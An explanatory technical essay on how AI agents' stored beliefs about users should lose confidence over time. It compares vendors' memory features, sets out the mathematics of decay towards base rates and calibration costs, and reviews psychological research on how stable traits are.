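# Decay schedules for what AI agents infer about their users

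## What an agent believes about its user, and how that belief ages

AI agents are language-model systems that carry out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. Many of them now keep a memory between conversations, and the memory fills with claims about the person: where she works, what she eats, how long she likes an answer to be. A decay schedule is a rule that lowers the agent's confidence in such a claim, or stops its use, as time passes without fresh evidence. Credit bureaus and recommender systems have long worked under rules of this kind. Whether an agent's beliefs about a person should expire by default is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the beliefs are, how the agent came by them and how long each kind stays true. ("Belief" here means a stored claim that shapes the agent's output. The word implies nothing about a mind.)

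### One user over a year

Ines, an invented user, starts working with an agent in January. In the first week she writes that she cycles to work and asks for a route around a bad junction. In February she repeatedly asks the agent to shorten its answers, and it concludes that she likes them terse, though she never states this as a general preference. For ten days in March she writes late at night and mentions sleeping badly and cancelling plans, and the agent concludes that she is in a low mood. In April, while asking for a recipe, she says she is allergic to nuts. In September she changes jobs and starts taking the train, but she doesn't tell the agent because none of her requests involve trains.

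| Claim about Ines | How the agent got it | Stored | Last supported | In December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles to work | She stated it | January | June | False since September |
| Likes terse answers | The agent inferred it | February | November | True |
| Is in a low mood | The agent inferred it | March | March | False since April |
| Is allergic to nuts | She stated it | April | April | True |

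A user's statement is better evidence than an agent's guess on the day she makes it, but it does not stay true for longer. Over Ines's year, one of her two statements and one of the agent's two inferences went out of date, so knowing that she said something outright is not enough to decide whether to keep it.

Psychologists instead distinguish a trait, which is a lasting tendency, from a state, which is a passing condition such as a mood or a current need. This distinction works better here, because the taste for terse answers behaves like a trait and the low mood is clearly a state. The commute fits neither category well. It is a habit that holds steady for years and then ends in a day because of some event in her life.

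Nobody has mentioned the allergy or the low mood since spring, so a rule based only on a belief's age and how long it has gone unmentioned treats them alike. Yet Ines could end up in hospital if the agent forgot her allergy, whereas she would benefit if it forgot her low mood.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Neither figure shows how many traits were inferred, because the system can save something the user said explicitly, and users can describe their own psychology. Dash also found that 84% of the entries were based directly on what the user had provided. This suggests that the system records conversations faithfully, but an entry that perfectly matches a January conversation can still be false by December.

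### From conversation to prompt

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next by itself. Software around the model provides memory by extracting claims from conversations, storing them, and inserting some of them into later prompts.

Salesforce's *Agentic Memory* documents a feature that businesses use to give their customer-facing and internal agents a memory. The agent sends each message to a data platform. At intervals during the session, the platform extracts memories from the accumulated messages and links them to a single identity for the person, which persists across agents and channels. The memories are either summaries of the conversation or claims about the person, which Salesforce divides into profile facts (name, employer, relationships) and preferences. Other companies time extraction differently. Anthropic's Claude saves memories as the user chats,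 while ChatGPT also runs a background process that draws on many past chats together. Extraction can go well beyond what the user said. Gemini Enterprise infers a user's stylistic preferences and location from recent conversations, according to Google's *Configure personalization and memory*.

An agent stores what it believes about a user in one of three forms, and the form determines how easily a belief can age. In a list of separate text entries, each claim can carry its own date. In a profile that software keeps rewriting as a whole, the claims get merged, and the sentence about Ines's commute may no longer have its own date. A developer can also train a model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) on one user's data. A decay schedule then has no entry to act on, so weakening or removing a belief would require retraining.

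An old belief affects an agent's answer when the software inserts it into the model's prompt. Salesforce's *Agentic Memory and Context in Data 360* describes a system in which the agent calls a function that assembles the relevant context and returns it on demand. If Ines asks in November when she should leave for a nine o'clock meeting, the software finds "cycles to work" and places it in the prompt, and the model calculates a cycling time to an office she left in September. Unless the prompt also includes the claim's date, the model cannot determine that the claim is ten months old.

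### The belief record

To support a decay schedule, a belief record needs at least five fields: the claim, the confidence in it, its source (including whether the user stated it), the date the agent stored it, and the date evidence last supported it.

Salesforce's *Ai Participant Insight DMO* lists the fields in the database object that holds these memories in a working product. The fields include the memory's content, a confidence score that the language model assigns, and a reference to the conversation entry or session behind the memory. Others record the creation date, a status of active or inactive, and a timestamp after which the memory counts as "stale or invalid". That timestamp is a hard expiry, a fixed date after which the system should no longer use the memory.

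Two of the five have no dedicated field in that list, which doesn't record when evidence last supported the claim or whether the user stated it or the model inferred it. A free-form field for extra attributes could hold both. The missing date matters because a schedule that counts from creation would treat Ines's taste for terse answers, stored in February, as older than her allergy, stored in April, even though she confirmed that taste in November. Salesforce's preferences fade unless something reinforces them, so the system must track reinforcement somehow, perhaps by writing a new record each time, but the field list doesn't show how.

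### Stale beliefs and honest numbers

A stale belief is one that was right when the agent stored it but is wrong now. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives an example. A user on a trip to Singapore asks for a dinner recommendation. Later, at home in California, the same user asks for take-out that is still open, and the assistant lists round-the-clock restaurants in Singapore, relying on stored information that was correct during the trip.

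Staleness differs from plain error in how it affects calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often beliefs prove true. Suppose an agent stores 100 inferences at a confidence of 0.75, and 75 of them are true that day, so it is perfectly calibrated. Over the next year, 20 of those 75 become false without the agent learning of it, and none of the false ones becomes true. The agent is now overconfident, because only 55 of the inferences are true and its confidence in each is still 0.75.

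Of the 45 false beliefs at the end of that year, 20 are stale and 25 were wrong from the start. A decay schedule is meant for the 20 stale beliefs, but it lowers confidence in every belief, including the 25 that were always wrong and the 55 that are still correct. Much of the argument over expiry by default is about who is worse off when an agent loses confidence in correct beliefs.

As evidence that Ines is in a low mood gets older, the agent's confidence should fall towards the base rate, which is the share of users in general who are in a low mood at any given time. That is the sensible estimate when the agent has no recent evidence about her. Confidence should not fall to zero, because that would mean the agent was certain she is not in a low mood.

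### Four things that pass for forgetting

Product pages and research papers use "forget" and "decay" for at least four operations, and these have quite different effects on Ines.

Once its confidence that the user cycles to work has fallen from 0.95 to 0.6, a well-designed agent might ask whether she still does before it plans her morning. It keeps the belief, but with a confidence that reflects the current uncertainty.

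Lowering a record's retrieval rank makes it less likely to reach the prompt but doesn't change the agent's confidence in it. This is the worst of the four for the allergy, because the agent could hold the claim at 0.99 and still suggest a walnut cake if fresher records about baking filled the available space. It is also a weak defence against the old low mood, since a message about feeling tired could match that record closely enough to retrieve it with its confidence unchanged.

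Exclusion keeps the record and stops its use. In Salesforce's object, a record becomes inactive when a user's update or a periodic clean-up supersedes it, and searches can then filter it out. Claude's "Pause memory" setting excludes everything at once. Claude keeps its existing memories but neither uses them nor adds to them. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" is weaker than exclusion. According to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, it reduces future references to a piece of information and leaves the original source in place. A user who clicks the button may well expect it to do more.

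Deleting an agent's record of a belief about its user often doesn't remove the belief, because the agent can infer it again from any evidence that remains. To clear something from ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat in which she first shared the information and any other source where it appears, such as a file or a connected app. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Google gives similar instructions for Gemini's Personal Intelligence, which draws on services such as Gmail and Photos. The user must delete the chats and disconnect the app, because either one can supply the information again if left in place.

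In Salesforce's documentation, preferences carry a confidence score and "decay by default and lose relevance over time". The score suggests that confidence falls, while "relevance" suggests that rank falls. The documentation does not specify which of them the decay acts on.

### What the makers of current assistants say

As of late 2026, among four large makers (Salesforce, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), only Salesforce states a decay rule for beliefs about the user in its product documentation. In its system, preferences fade unless new evidence reinforces them. Explicit statements get higher confidence than inferences, whose confidence cannot exceed 0.75. Profile facts persist indefinitely, and conversation summaries persist until someone deletes them.

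The cap is a sensible precaution against overconfident guesses, but it doesn't account for their age. Because it only sets a maximum, a guess that deserves 0.4 can still enter at 0.75. Salesforce gives no half-life (the time it takes for the part of a belief's confidence above the base rate to fall by half), so an outsider cannot tell whether a preference fades in a week or in five years. The division into facts and preferences is also questionable, because the "durable" facts that never decay include a person's role, company and deadlines. People change jobs, and deadlines pass. Ines's low mood could fade from her preferences but remain in the summary of a March conversation.

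OpenAI's first memory feature, released in April 2024, kept a list of saved memories, which the company says "tend to go stale over time". When its replacement came out, the news site Thurrott quoted OpenAI as saying that saved memories could also contradict one another. The replacement rewrites memories in the background instead of fading them. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This suits beliefs that contain their own end date. "Ines is in a low mood" has no end date, and OpenAI has published nothing that explains when the system would put it into the past tense. The help page for ChatGPT's memory gives no expiry period for saved memories, which remain available in the older, list-based version of the feature. According to the page, information drawn from chat history can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful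 to remember.

Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes both the current memory and an older version that some Enterprise customers still have. The older version builds one summary from the user's chats and refreshes it every 24 hours. When a conversation expires under the customer's retention settings, the summary changes to match, so a belief can lapse with its source. The current version stores separate topics that users can read and edit one at a time, but these stay when the conversation behind them expires or the user deletes it. The help page gives no other rule for when they decay.

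Claude does not store sensitive topics, including health, unless the user switches them on. This default would probably block both Ines's low mood and her nut allergy, because it filters by how private a matter is, not by how long it lasts. Claude would avoid keeping a stale belief about her mood, but it would also fail to remember an allergy that still affects her safety.

The October 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets the default for automatic deletion of a user's chats at 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or never. Instructions the user has asked Gemini to save stay until she deletes them. One example in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* is "Remember that I don't own a car", which for many people is only temporarily true.

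Gemini also keeps a memory summary, an editable account of what it has gathered about the user, for which the privacy notice gives no retention period. According to the notice, deleting a chat stops Gemini from personalising with information from that chat. If automatic deletion has the same effect, the 18-month limit on chats is an indirect hard expiry for anything Gemini inferred from a conversation and found no further support for. Its record of Ines's low mood would then outlast the mood itself by well over a year. Its record of her allergy, if she mentioned it only in that one recipe request, would expire about a month after the record of her mood.

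## Decay functions and what they do to accuracy

How fast an agent's confidence should fall depends on how the trait changes, but an 18-month limit applies equally to a mood and an allergy. For the simplest kind of change, the correct decay can be calculated exactly and used as a standard for judging cruder rules.

### A trait that switches at random

Suppose that 30% of users like terse answers at any given time, and that people gain and lose this taste at random. An agent has inferred the taste in 1,000 users with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.9, so 900 of them have it. Each day about 0.27% of those who have the taste lose it, and about 0.12% of those who lack it gain it. On the first day two or three of the 900 lose it and hardly any of the other 100 gain it. The total keeps falling, more and more slowly, until it reaches 300, where losses and gains balance at about 0.8 users a day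 each.

Write λ for the daily rate at which people lose the trait, μ for the rate at which people without it gain it, and p for the probability that a given user has it now. Then p changes by μ(1 − p) − λp per day. The change is zero when p equals μ/(λ + μ), which is the base rate b. Any gap between p and b shrinks by the same proportion every day, so it halves in a fixed time, the half-life h, which equals 0.693/(λ + μ). If the agent starts with confidence c and gets no evidence for t days, its confidence should be

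p(t) = b + (c − b) × 2^(−t/h)

With the rates above, the half-life is 180 days. Confidence should fall from 0.9 to 0.6 after 180 days, to 0.45 after 360 and to about 0.34 after 720.

The half-life is shorter than the time people typically keep the trait. Half of those who have the trait lose it within 257 days (h divided by 1 − b), but the gap halves sooner because other people gain the trait in the meantime. A developer who measured how long users keep a taste and entered that figure as h would make the agent overconfident.

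The same formula appears in work on agents that rely on facts about their surroundings. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) describes a system that decides when an agent should recheck what it was told at the start, such as whether a path is open or which price band applies. The system tracks the probability that each fact has gone stale. Without fresh evidence, that probability rises towards a long-run level, following the formula's curve turned upside down.

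### What a wrong rate costs

The Brier score makes it possible to put a price on a bad schedule. Suppose the agent states a confidence s and the true probability is p. With probability p the user has the trait and the penalty is (1 − s)²; otherwise the penalty is s². The expected score is therefore p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which rearranges to

p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The agent cannot reduce the p(1 − p) part, because it comes from real uncertainty about the user. The (s − p)² part is the error added when the agent states s instead of p.

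Suppose an agent holds beliefs with a base rate of 0.3 and an initial confidence of 0.9, and 360 days pass without evidence. If the true half-life is 180 days, 45% of these beliefs are true by then. An agent that never lowered its confidence still states 0.9, so its expected score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.450. If the true half-life is 20 years, 88% of the beliefs are true, and the same agent scores 0.106.

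| What the agent states after 360 days | Expected Brier score if the half-life is 180 days | Expected Brier score if the half-life is 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (no decay) | 0.450 | 0.106 |
| 0.45 (decay with a 180-day half-life) | 0.248 | 0.290 |
| 0.30 (reset to the base rate) | 0.270 | 0.442 |

When the 180-day schedule is right, it removes almost half of the expected error. The remaining error, 0.248, is still hardly better than the 0.25 an agent would get by answering 0.5 every time. Decay lowers the agent's confidence to match how little it knows, but the agent can learn more only from new evidence. The year-old evidence reduces the expected error by just 0.022, the difference between correct decay and a complete reset.

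For a lasting trait, the 180-day schedule nearly triples the expected error compared with leaving the belief alone, and resetting to the base rate quadruples it. In this example, the 180-day schedule is more accurate than no decay at 360 days only if the true half-life is below about 530 days. A developer can therefore underestimate the half-life by a factor of nearly three and still improve accuracy, but a person's lasting traits may well have longer half-lives than that.

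If an agent can't tell which kind of trait it has found, and the two half-lives are equally likely, the best single number after 360 days is the average of 0.45 and 0.88, which is 0.665. Using it gives an average score of 0.223, compared with 0.278 with no decay and 0.269 with the 180-day schedule applied to everything. An agent that could tell the two kinds apart would score 0.177. Hedging between the rates therefore provides more than half of the available improvement over no decay, and the rest requires sorting traits by how long they last.

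Experiments on agents show losses from errors in both directions. Wu and colleagues compared ERRAND with a policy that rechecks facts on a calendar set from published half-lives. The two did equally well while the simulated world changed slowly, but when it changed faster than the calendar allowed for, the calendar policy's success rate fell from 68.3% to 46.7%. ERRAND's stayed between 66.5% and 69.7% across a tenfold range of speeds. The facts were about software tools, and nobody has shown that beliefs about people would produce losses of the same size, but the mechanism is the same for any subject, because a fixed rate does well only as long as it matches the rate of change.

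Keeping old beliefs at full strength can be worse than having no memory. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, gave simulated agents a stream of tasks and then reversed which tools worked, without announcing it. After the reversal, agents that kept every stored lesson succeeded on 21% of the tasks, while agents with no memory succeeded on 31%. According to the paper, an agent would do better with an empty store if the chance that the software retrieves a stale entry, multiplied by the chance that the agent follows it, exceeds the benefit of whatever is still correct in memory. A full reversal is the worst case for old beliefs, since the experimenters made the old lessons wrong on purpose, and few users change everything about themselves in one day.

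### Why confidence should not fall to zero

Some agent memories multiply the original confidence by a factor that shrinks with age, so confidence approaches zero regardless of the base rate. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes software for running agents over long periods, sets confidence to its original value times 2^(−age/half-life), with a default half-life of 30 days. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) uses the same exponential form in a memory designed to separate real changes of preference from planted ones.

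Decaying confidence to zero instead of to the base rate makes the agent less accurate. An agent that uses the correct 180-day half-life for the taste for terse answers, but decays to zero, states 0.225 after 360 days and has an expected score of 0.298. It would have done better to discard its evidence and state the base rate, which scores 0.270. With a 30-day half-life, its confidence after 360 days is practically zero and its expected score is 0.450. No decay at all gives the same score, because the true figure of 0.45 is halfway between 0 and 0.9.

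Decaying to zero causes more error when the trait is common. Hardly anyone works for any particular small company, so the base rate for a claim that a user works there is close to zero, and the two formulas nearly agree. But if 80% of users like bullet points, and an agent inferred long ago that a user likes them, decaying to zero will eventually make the agent treat that user as someone who almost certainly dislikes them.

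Decay to zero is also less harmful if the number serves only as a weight for ranking records. *Springdrift* applies decayed confidence to decisions as well as to retrieval, so its number seems to be more than a ranking weight. However, it calculates decay when it reads a record and never overwrites the stored confidence, so a developer who later finds a better rate or a base rate can apply it to every old belief.

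Wu and colleagues tested something close to the choice between decay to zero and decay to the base rate. ERRAND allows for a fact that has changed to change back. When they removed that possibility, the system's confidence in a stored fact decayed to zero if no fresh evidence arrived, and success fell by 5.0 percentage points.

*PersonaTree* (Hou, Song and colleagues, 2026) returns confidence to a baseline, with slower or no decay for kinds of content that should last. It shrinks the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which makes it easy to add supporting and conflicting evidence. For a trait that switches at random, this makes very confident beliefs decay too slowly. A belief held at 0.99 with a base rate of 0.3 should fall to 0.645 after one half-life, but halving the gap in log-odds leaves it at 0.87. The error is smaller for a belief that starts at 0.9, which falls to 0.66 instead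 of 0.6. The extra persistence is unjustified under this model, because being nearly certain how a user felt in January doesn't make a change in February less likely.

Choosing the base rate also takes care. If an agent has good evidence that one user's mood drops every winter, its confidence should decay toward her own long-run pattern rather than the average for other users.

### When the chance of change varies

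The formula assumes that the trait is equally likely to change on any day. Statisticians use "hazard" to mean the chance that something ends now, given that it has lasted until now. Each common decay rule makes a different assumption about the hazard.

| Rule | Chance of change it implies | A belief it suits | A belief it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | None, ever | Date of birth | A mood |
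| Hard expiry | None until a set date, then certain | A booked trip | A habit with no natural end |
| Exponential decay | The same every day | A habit that many kinds of event could end | A six-month contract |
| Power-law decay | Lower the longer the belief has lasted | One drawn from a mix of passing and lasting traits | A lease about to run out |
| Change-point detection | A starting guess, revised with each observation | Behaviour the agent sees often | A change the agent can't observe |

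**Hard expiry** is exactly right when a fact has a known end date, such as a trip that ends on the 14th. For a trait that switches at random, it is wrong just before and just after the expiry date. With a half-life of 180 days and expiry at day 180, the agent states a probability of 0.9 the day before expiry and 0.3 the day after, when the right answer is about 0.6 on both days. The approach is still popular because a date is easy to explain to users and easy to enforce.

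The best-known support for power-law decay comes from a study of human memory. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler (1991) asked how the chance of needing a piece of information depends on the time since it last came up. They used two years of *New York Times* headlines, speech addressed to children, and nearly five years of Anderson's own e-mail. For each word or sender, they looked at the last hundred days (or utterances) and calculated the odds that it would appear in the next one. The odds fell as a power of the time elapsed, with exponents of 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for e-mail, so each doubling of the gap cut the odds by 40 to 44%, whether from one day to two or from 40 to 80. An exponential curve did not fit any of the three datasets.

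This finding is about whether information will be needed, while an agent's confidence is about whether the information is true. Ines's nut allergy came up once, in April, so under the power law it is unlikely to be needed on any given day in December, even though it is still just as true. The curve is therefore a reasonable guide to which records an agent should keep easy to retrieve, but it is very little help in deciding which ones to doubt.

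Anderson and Schooler's explanation for the curve does carry over. Items differ in how useful they are and in how quickly they go out of use, so an item that has lasted a long time is probably one of the durable ones. Beliefs about people may differ in the same way. Suppose again that half the beliefs have a half-life of 180 days and half have one of 20 years, and that all start at 0.9 with a base rate of 0.3. The proportion that is true falls to 0.74 after 180 days, 0.665 after 360, 0.60 after 720 and 0.56 after 1,440. The curve drops quickly at first and then flattens. An agent that has to treat its beliefs as one pool should use a curve of roughly this shape, even though each belief decays exponentially.

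Change-point detection looks for signs of change in the data instead of relying on elapsed time. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes an algorithm that maintains a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last abrupt change. When a new observation arrives, each run either continues or ends, and the hazard is the prior probability that it ends. The algorithm then gives more weight to run lengths whose past data predicted the new observation well. Adams and MacKay ran it on measurements taken while drilling a well, and the estimated run length dropped to zero where the readings jumped.

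Suppose Ines has asked for a shorter answer in 80% of her sessions, her taste has a 1% chance of changing each session, and after a change every possible rate of asking is equally likely. If she doesn't ask for a shorter answer in one session, the probability that her taste has changed is about 2.5%. After three such sessions in a row it is 30%, and after five it is 88%. A fixed 180-day schedule would have barely weakened the belief over those five sessions, and it would have weakened it needlessly over a summer when she rarely used the agent.

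The method helps little when the agent sees no relevant behaviour. Ines never mentions the train, so the algorithm has nothing to compare with her old cycling habit and can rely only on the hazard. If the hazard is constant, the chance that no change has happened shrinks exponentially over time, as in the formula for random switching. Adams and MacKay also treat the situation after a change as independent of the one before. That is plausible for layers of rock, but a user who moves from terse answers to slightly longer ones has changed less, and an agent that discarded everything it knew about her taste would have to relearn most of it.

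### Traits that come in degrees

Many preferences are matters of degree. Ines, for example, has a preferred answer length, and it may drift. The usual tool for tracking a drifting quantity is the Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty.

The simplest version needs two settings. The process variance q describes how much the true value wanders between one observation and the next. The observation noise r describes how far a single observation tends to lie from the true value, perhaps because she was in a hurry that day. Call the variance of the estimate's error P. Each round, the filter

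- adds q to P, because the preference may have moved;
- calculates the gain K = P/(P + r);
- moves the estimate a fraction K of the way towards the new observation;
- multiplies P by 1 − K, because it has learned something.

If observations keep arriving, P settles where drift adds as much uncertainty as evidence removes, at P² = q(P + r). At q/r = 0.01 the gain settles at about 0.095. Each new observation then multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.905, so an observation loses half its weight after about seven new ones. At q/r = 1 the gain is 0.62, and a single irritable message would move the estimate 62% of the way to the value that message suggests. At q/r = 0.0001 an observation takes about 69 new ones to lose half its weight, and the agent would be very slow to notice that a user had changed.

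The Kalman filter separates two effects that a single confidence score combines: old observations lose weight when new ones arrive, and uncertainty grows during silence while the estimate stays the same. With q/r (the ratio of process noise variance to observation noise variance) at 0.01, the gain rises to 0.52 after 100 periods without an observation, so the user's next action counts slightly more than all earlier observations combined.

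Chess has used such a system for decades. Glickman invented the Glicko system in the mid-1990s and describes it, along with an extension, in *Glicko-Boost*. Glicko gives each player a rating and a "ratings deviation", a measure of how uncertain the rating is. At the end of each rating period, the system squares the deviation, adds a constant, and takes the square root, capping the result at 350. A player rated 2000 with a deviation of 50 has a 95% range of about 1902 to 2098. If the constant is set so that a deviation of 50 would reach 350 in 100 idle periods, then after ten idle periods her rating is still 2000, but her deviation is 120 and her range is about 1764 to 2236. Her next few games will then move her rating much further than they would have before the break.

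For a preference such as answer length, keeping the estimate and widening its uncertainty, as Glicko does, seems fairer than fading the estimate itself. This doesn't work for a yes-or-no belief stored as one number, because lowering 0.9 to 0.6 changes both the estimate and the uncertainty. Glicko also keeps the old rating as its best guess however long a player has been away, which is correct only if strength drifts without any pull towards the average. If there is such a pull, the estimate should move towards the population average, much as a yes-or-no belief falls to the base rate, and the uncertainty should level off at the ordinary spread between people.

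Glickman's extension relaxes the assumption that everyone changes at the same rate. He lets the growth in uncertainty depend on the player's rating, since stronger players may be steadier, and he chose the settings by how well the system predicted games. He also widens the deviation when a player does far better than expected. In his worked example, a player rated 2075 scores 5.5 points from six games against much higher-rated opponents. The adjustment raises the deviation from 120 to 153 before the system recalculates, and the player finishes at 2330 instead of 2265. This works much like change-point detection, because surprising evidence makes the system give more weight to the possibility that the player has changed.

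### How a good average hides bad old beliefs

An agent can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated about what it learned long ago. For example, an agent might hold 1,000 beliefs, each with a stated confidence of 0.8. Of these, 900 are recent, and 82% of them are true. The other 100 are more than a year old, and 62% of them are true. In total 800 are true, so the agent appears perfectly calibrated, even though it is overconfident by 18 percentage points on the old beliefs.

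Correcting both groups would improve the overall Brier score by less than 0.004, so the problem is easy to miss in that score. When a product is gaining users, most of the beliefs in its memory are recent, and its average mostly reflects beliefs that have barely decayed. A developer has to measure calibration separately for beliefs of different ages to find out whether a schedule works.

Grouping beliefs by age alone can also hide errors. If passing and lasting traits are equally common, the hedging agent that states 0.665 for every year-old belief is calibrated within that age group, but it is overconfident about the passing traits and underconfident about the lasting ones, by about 21 points each.

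### Using a belief when an error is costly

Even when the agent's confidence p in a belief is perfectly calibrated, whether it should act on that belief also depends on the gain g from acting if the belief is true and the loss ℓ if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when p is greater than ℓ/(g + ℓ).

If the gain and loss from acting on the belief about Ines's cycling time are about equal, the threshold is 0.5. Acting on the belief about her allergy means leaving nuts out of a recipe. If the harm this avoids is 49 times as bad as a needlessly nut-free cake (a low estimate for a trip to hospital), the threshold is 0.02. An agent whose confidence in both beliefs had dropped to 0.3 should stop planning bicycle rides but keep leaving out the nuts.

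An agent should stop using a belief when its confidence falls to the threshold p*, which happens after h × log₂((c − b)/(p* − b)) days, where h is the half-life in days, c is the initial confidence and b is the base rate. For the preference for terse answers, with a half-life of 180 days and a threshold of 0.5, that is about 285 days. For an allergy with a base rate of 0.01, confidence takes 6.6 half-lives to fall from 0.99 to 0.02, and the half-life may itself be very long. If the threshold is below the base rate, confidence never reaches it. A hard expiry date can therefore be a sensible rule, provided that the developer bases it on how much harm an error would do as well as on the rate of change.

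The same two quantities can be used to decide when to ask the user. Wu and colleagues put the value of checking a belief at the smaller of (1 − p)ℓ and pg. The first is the expected loss a check could prevent if the agent is using the belief, and the second is the expected gain it could recover if the agent has set the belief aside. If ℓ and g are both 1, a check is worth 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5. The value is highest at the threshold and falls to zero when the agent is certain that the belief is true or that it is false. An agent that asked about its oldest beliefs first would often ask about things that make no difference to what it does.

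Wu and colleagues used their simulated world to compare policies that spent the same share of the agent's steps on rechecking. Calibration alone raised the success rate by 2.6 percentage points over a version with uncalibrated beliefs. Ranking the checks by value raised it by another 10.3 points.

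## How long human traits, moods and preferences last

The half-lives of 180 days and 20 years in the calculations above are invented. Psychologists have spent nearly a century measuring how long people's attributes last, mostly by giving the same people the same questionnaire on two dates. They have good figures for personality, fewer for attitudes and well-being, and hardly any for the small everyday preferences that fill an agent's memory.

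### Rank order and average level

The usual measure of stability is the retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's scores on two dates. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to the others, and 0 if the first score is no guide to the second. It is unaffected if everyone's score changes by the same amount. W. W. Norton's *Personality Development* illustrates this with three children who score 20, 40 and 60 for agreeableness and then, as young adults, 40, 60 and 80. Their retest correlation is 1.0, although each gained 20 points.

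In real groups, the average shifts and people change rank at the same time. Among the medical students in *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?*, average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations between the first year and the sixth, while the retest correlation was 0.50. How an agent words a belief therefore affects how long it stays true. If users in general came to prefer shorter answers, "Ines likes shorter answers than most users" would still be true, but "Ines likes answers of about 200 words" might not.

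A decay schedule can use the retest correlation directly. If a yes-or-no trait has a steady base rate, the agent's confidence should move toward that rate over time. The share of the gap between them that remains after t days should equal the correlation between people's true status today and their true status t days later. For example, if confidence starts at 0.9, the base rate is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.8, confidence should fall to 0.78. The half-life formula covers the special case in which the correlation halves over every period of a fixed length.

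### Separating error from real change

However, questionnaires measure people imperfectly. People misread questions or tick a different box because they slept badly, which lowers the retest correlation even if nobody has changed.

In the 1930s, the psychologist E. Lowell Kelly began a study of engaged couples, whom he retested twenty years later. *Personality over time a historic review* (2021), a post on Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, uses Kelly's results to show how much measurement error lowers retest correlations. For religious values, the correlation was 0.75 over one year and 0.60 over twenty. If the one-year figure reflected only real change, and people kept changing at that rate, the twenty-year correlation would be 0.003.

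Schimmack separates the two with a model that David Heise published in 1969. Error lowers every retest correlation by the same factor, however long the interval, whereas real change compounds from year to year. The observed correlation after t years is therefore

r(t) = R × s^t

where R is the reliability of the questionnaire and s is the true stability over one year. Dividing 0.60 by 0.75 removes R and leaves nineteen years of real change, so s is the nineteenth root of 0.8, or 0.988. R comes out at 0.76. A developer who took the raw one-year correlation at face value would give a belief about religious values a half-life of 2.4 years, when the corrected figure implies about 59. Social values changed fastest among the six kinds that Kelly measured, and even those have a half-life of about 17 years.

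The correction assumes a constant rate of change. It also counts anything that affected a person's answers on only one day as error, including a real mood. A psychologist studying lasting traits can safely discard these one-day effects, but an agent helping Ines on a bad evening can't.

Error should limit an agent's initial confidence in a belief, and change in the user should determine how fast that confidence falls. An agent with weak evidence for a lasting trait should start with modest confidence, perhaps 0.6, and then hardly lower it for years.

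### Personality over years and decades

Most of this research concerns the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low spirits). *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 3,217 retest correlations from 152 longitudinal studies. With the interval between tests held at 6.7 years, the average correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70.

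They also estimated how the correlation falls as the interval lengthens. Schimmack applied Heise's correction to those estimates.

| Interval | Observed retest correlation | Corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 5 years | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 10 years | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 20 years | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 40 years | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The observed correlation is 0.55 after one year and falls only another 0.06 over the next nine. Measurement error would produce a pattern like that, with a large immediate drop and a slow decline afterwards. A yearly stability of 0.98 means a half-life of about 34 years. An earlier meta-analysis by James Conley, from 1984, found the same yearly figure. People often underestimate this stability. According to Replication Index, only 11% of respondents to a Twitter poll knew that one-year stability exceeds 0.9, while 43% thought it was at most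 0.7. At 0.7 a year, almost nothing of a person's relative position would be left after a decade.

Later studies disagree about how stable personality is in the second half of life. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022) pooled newer studies with rank-order data on 178,503 people. It found that stability increased through childhood and adolescence, as in the older analysis, but found little evidence of any further increase after age 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer et al., 2021) found that stability followed an inverted U, declining in old age, and that changes in health accounted for the decline. The disagreement hardly matters for a decay schedule. All of these analyses support a shorter half-life for the youngest users, and a serious illness is a better reason to recheck an older user's traits than age alone.

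Bleidorn and colleagues also found that narrow traits are less stable than broad ones. This matters more to an agent, because most of what it infers is narrow. A preference for terse answers is much narrower than conscientiousness, so 34 years is better treated as an upper limit for such a belief than as an estimate.

### Curves that level off above zero

Heise's model implies that the correlation eventually reaches zero, so an old enough belief would be useless. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, showed that a single average isn't enough to determine whether this is true. Adult retest correlations for the Big Five average about 0.65, which fits both a curve that keeps falling towards zero and one that levels off at about 0.55.

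Fraley and Roberts sorted the data from the 2000 meta-analysis into a grid that paired age 1 with age 2, age 1 with age 10, and so on, to see the shape of the curve. The grid drew on 50,207 people in 124 samples. For neuroticism, the correlations between age 1 and later ages dropped quickly and then stayed at around 0.20 to 0.30. The grid has many gaps (no study connected age 8 with age 30, for example), but the correlations do not appear to be approaching zero.

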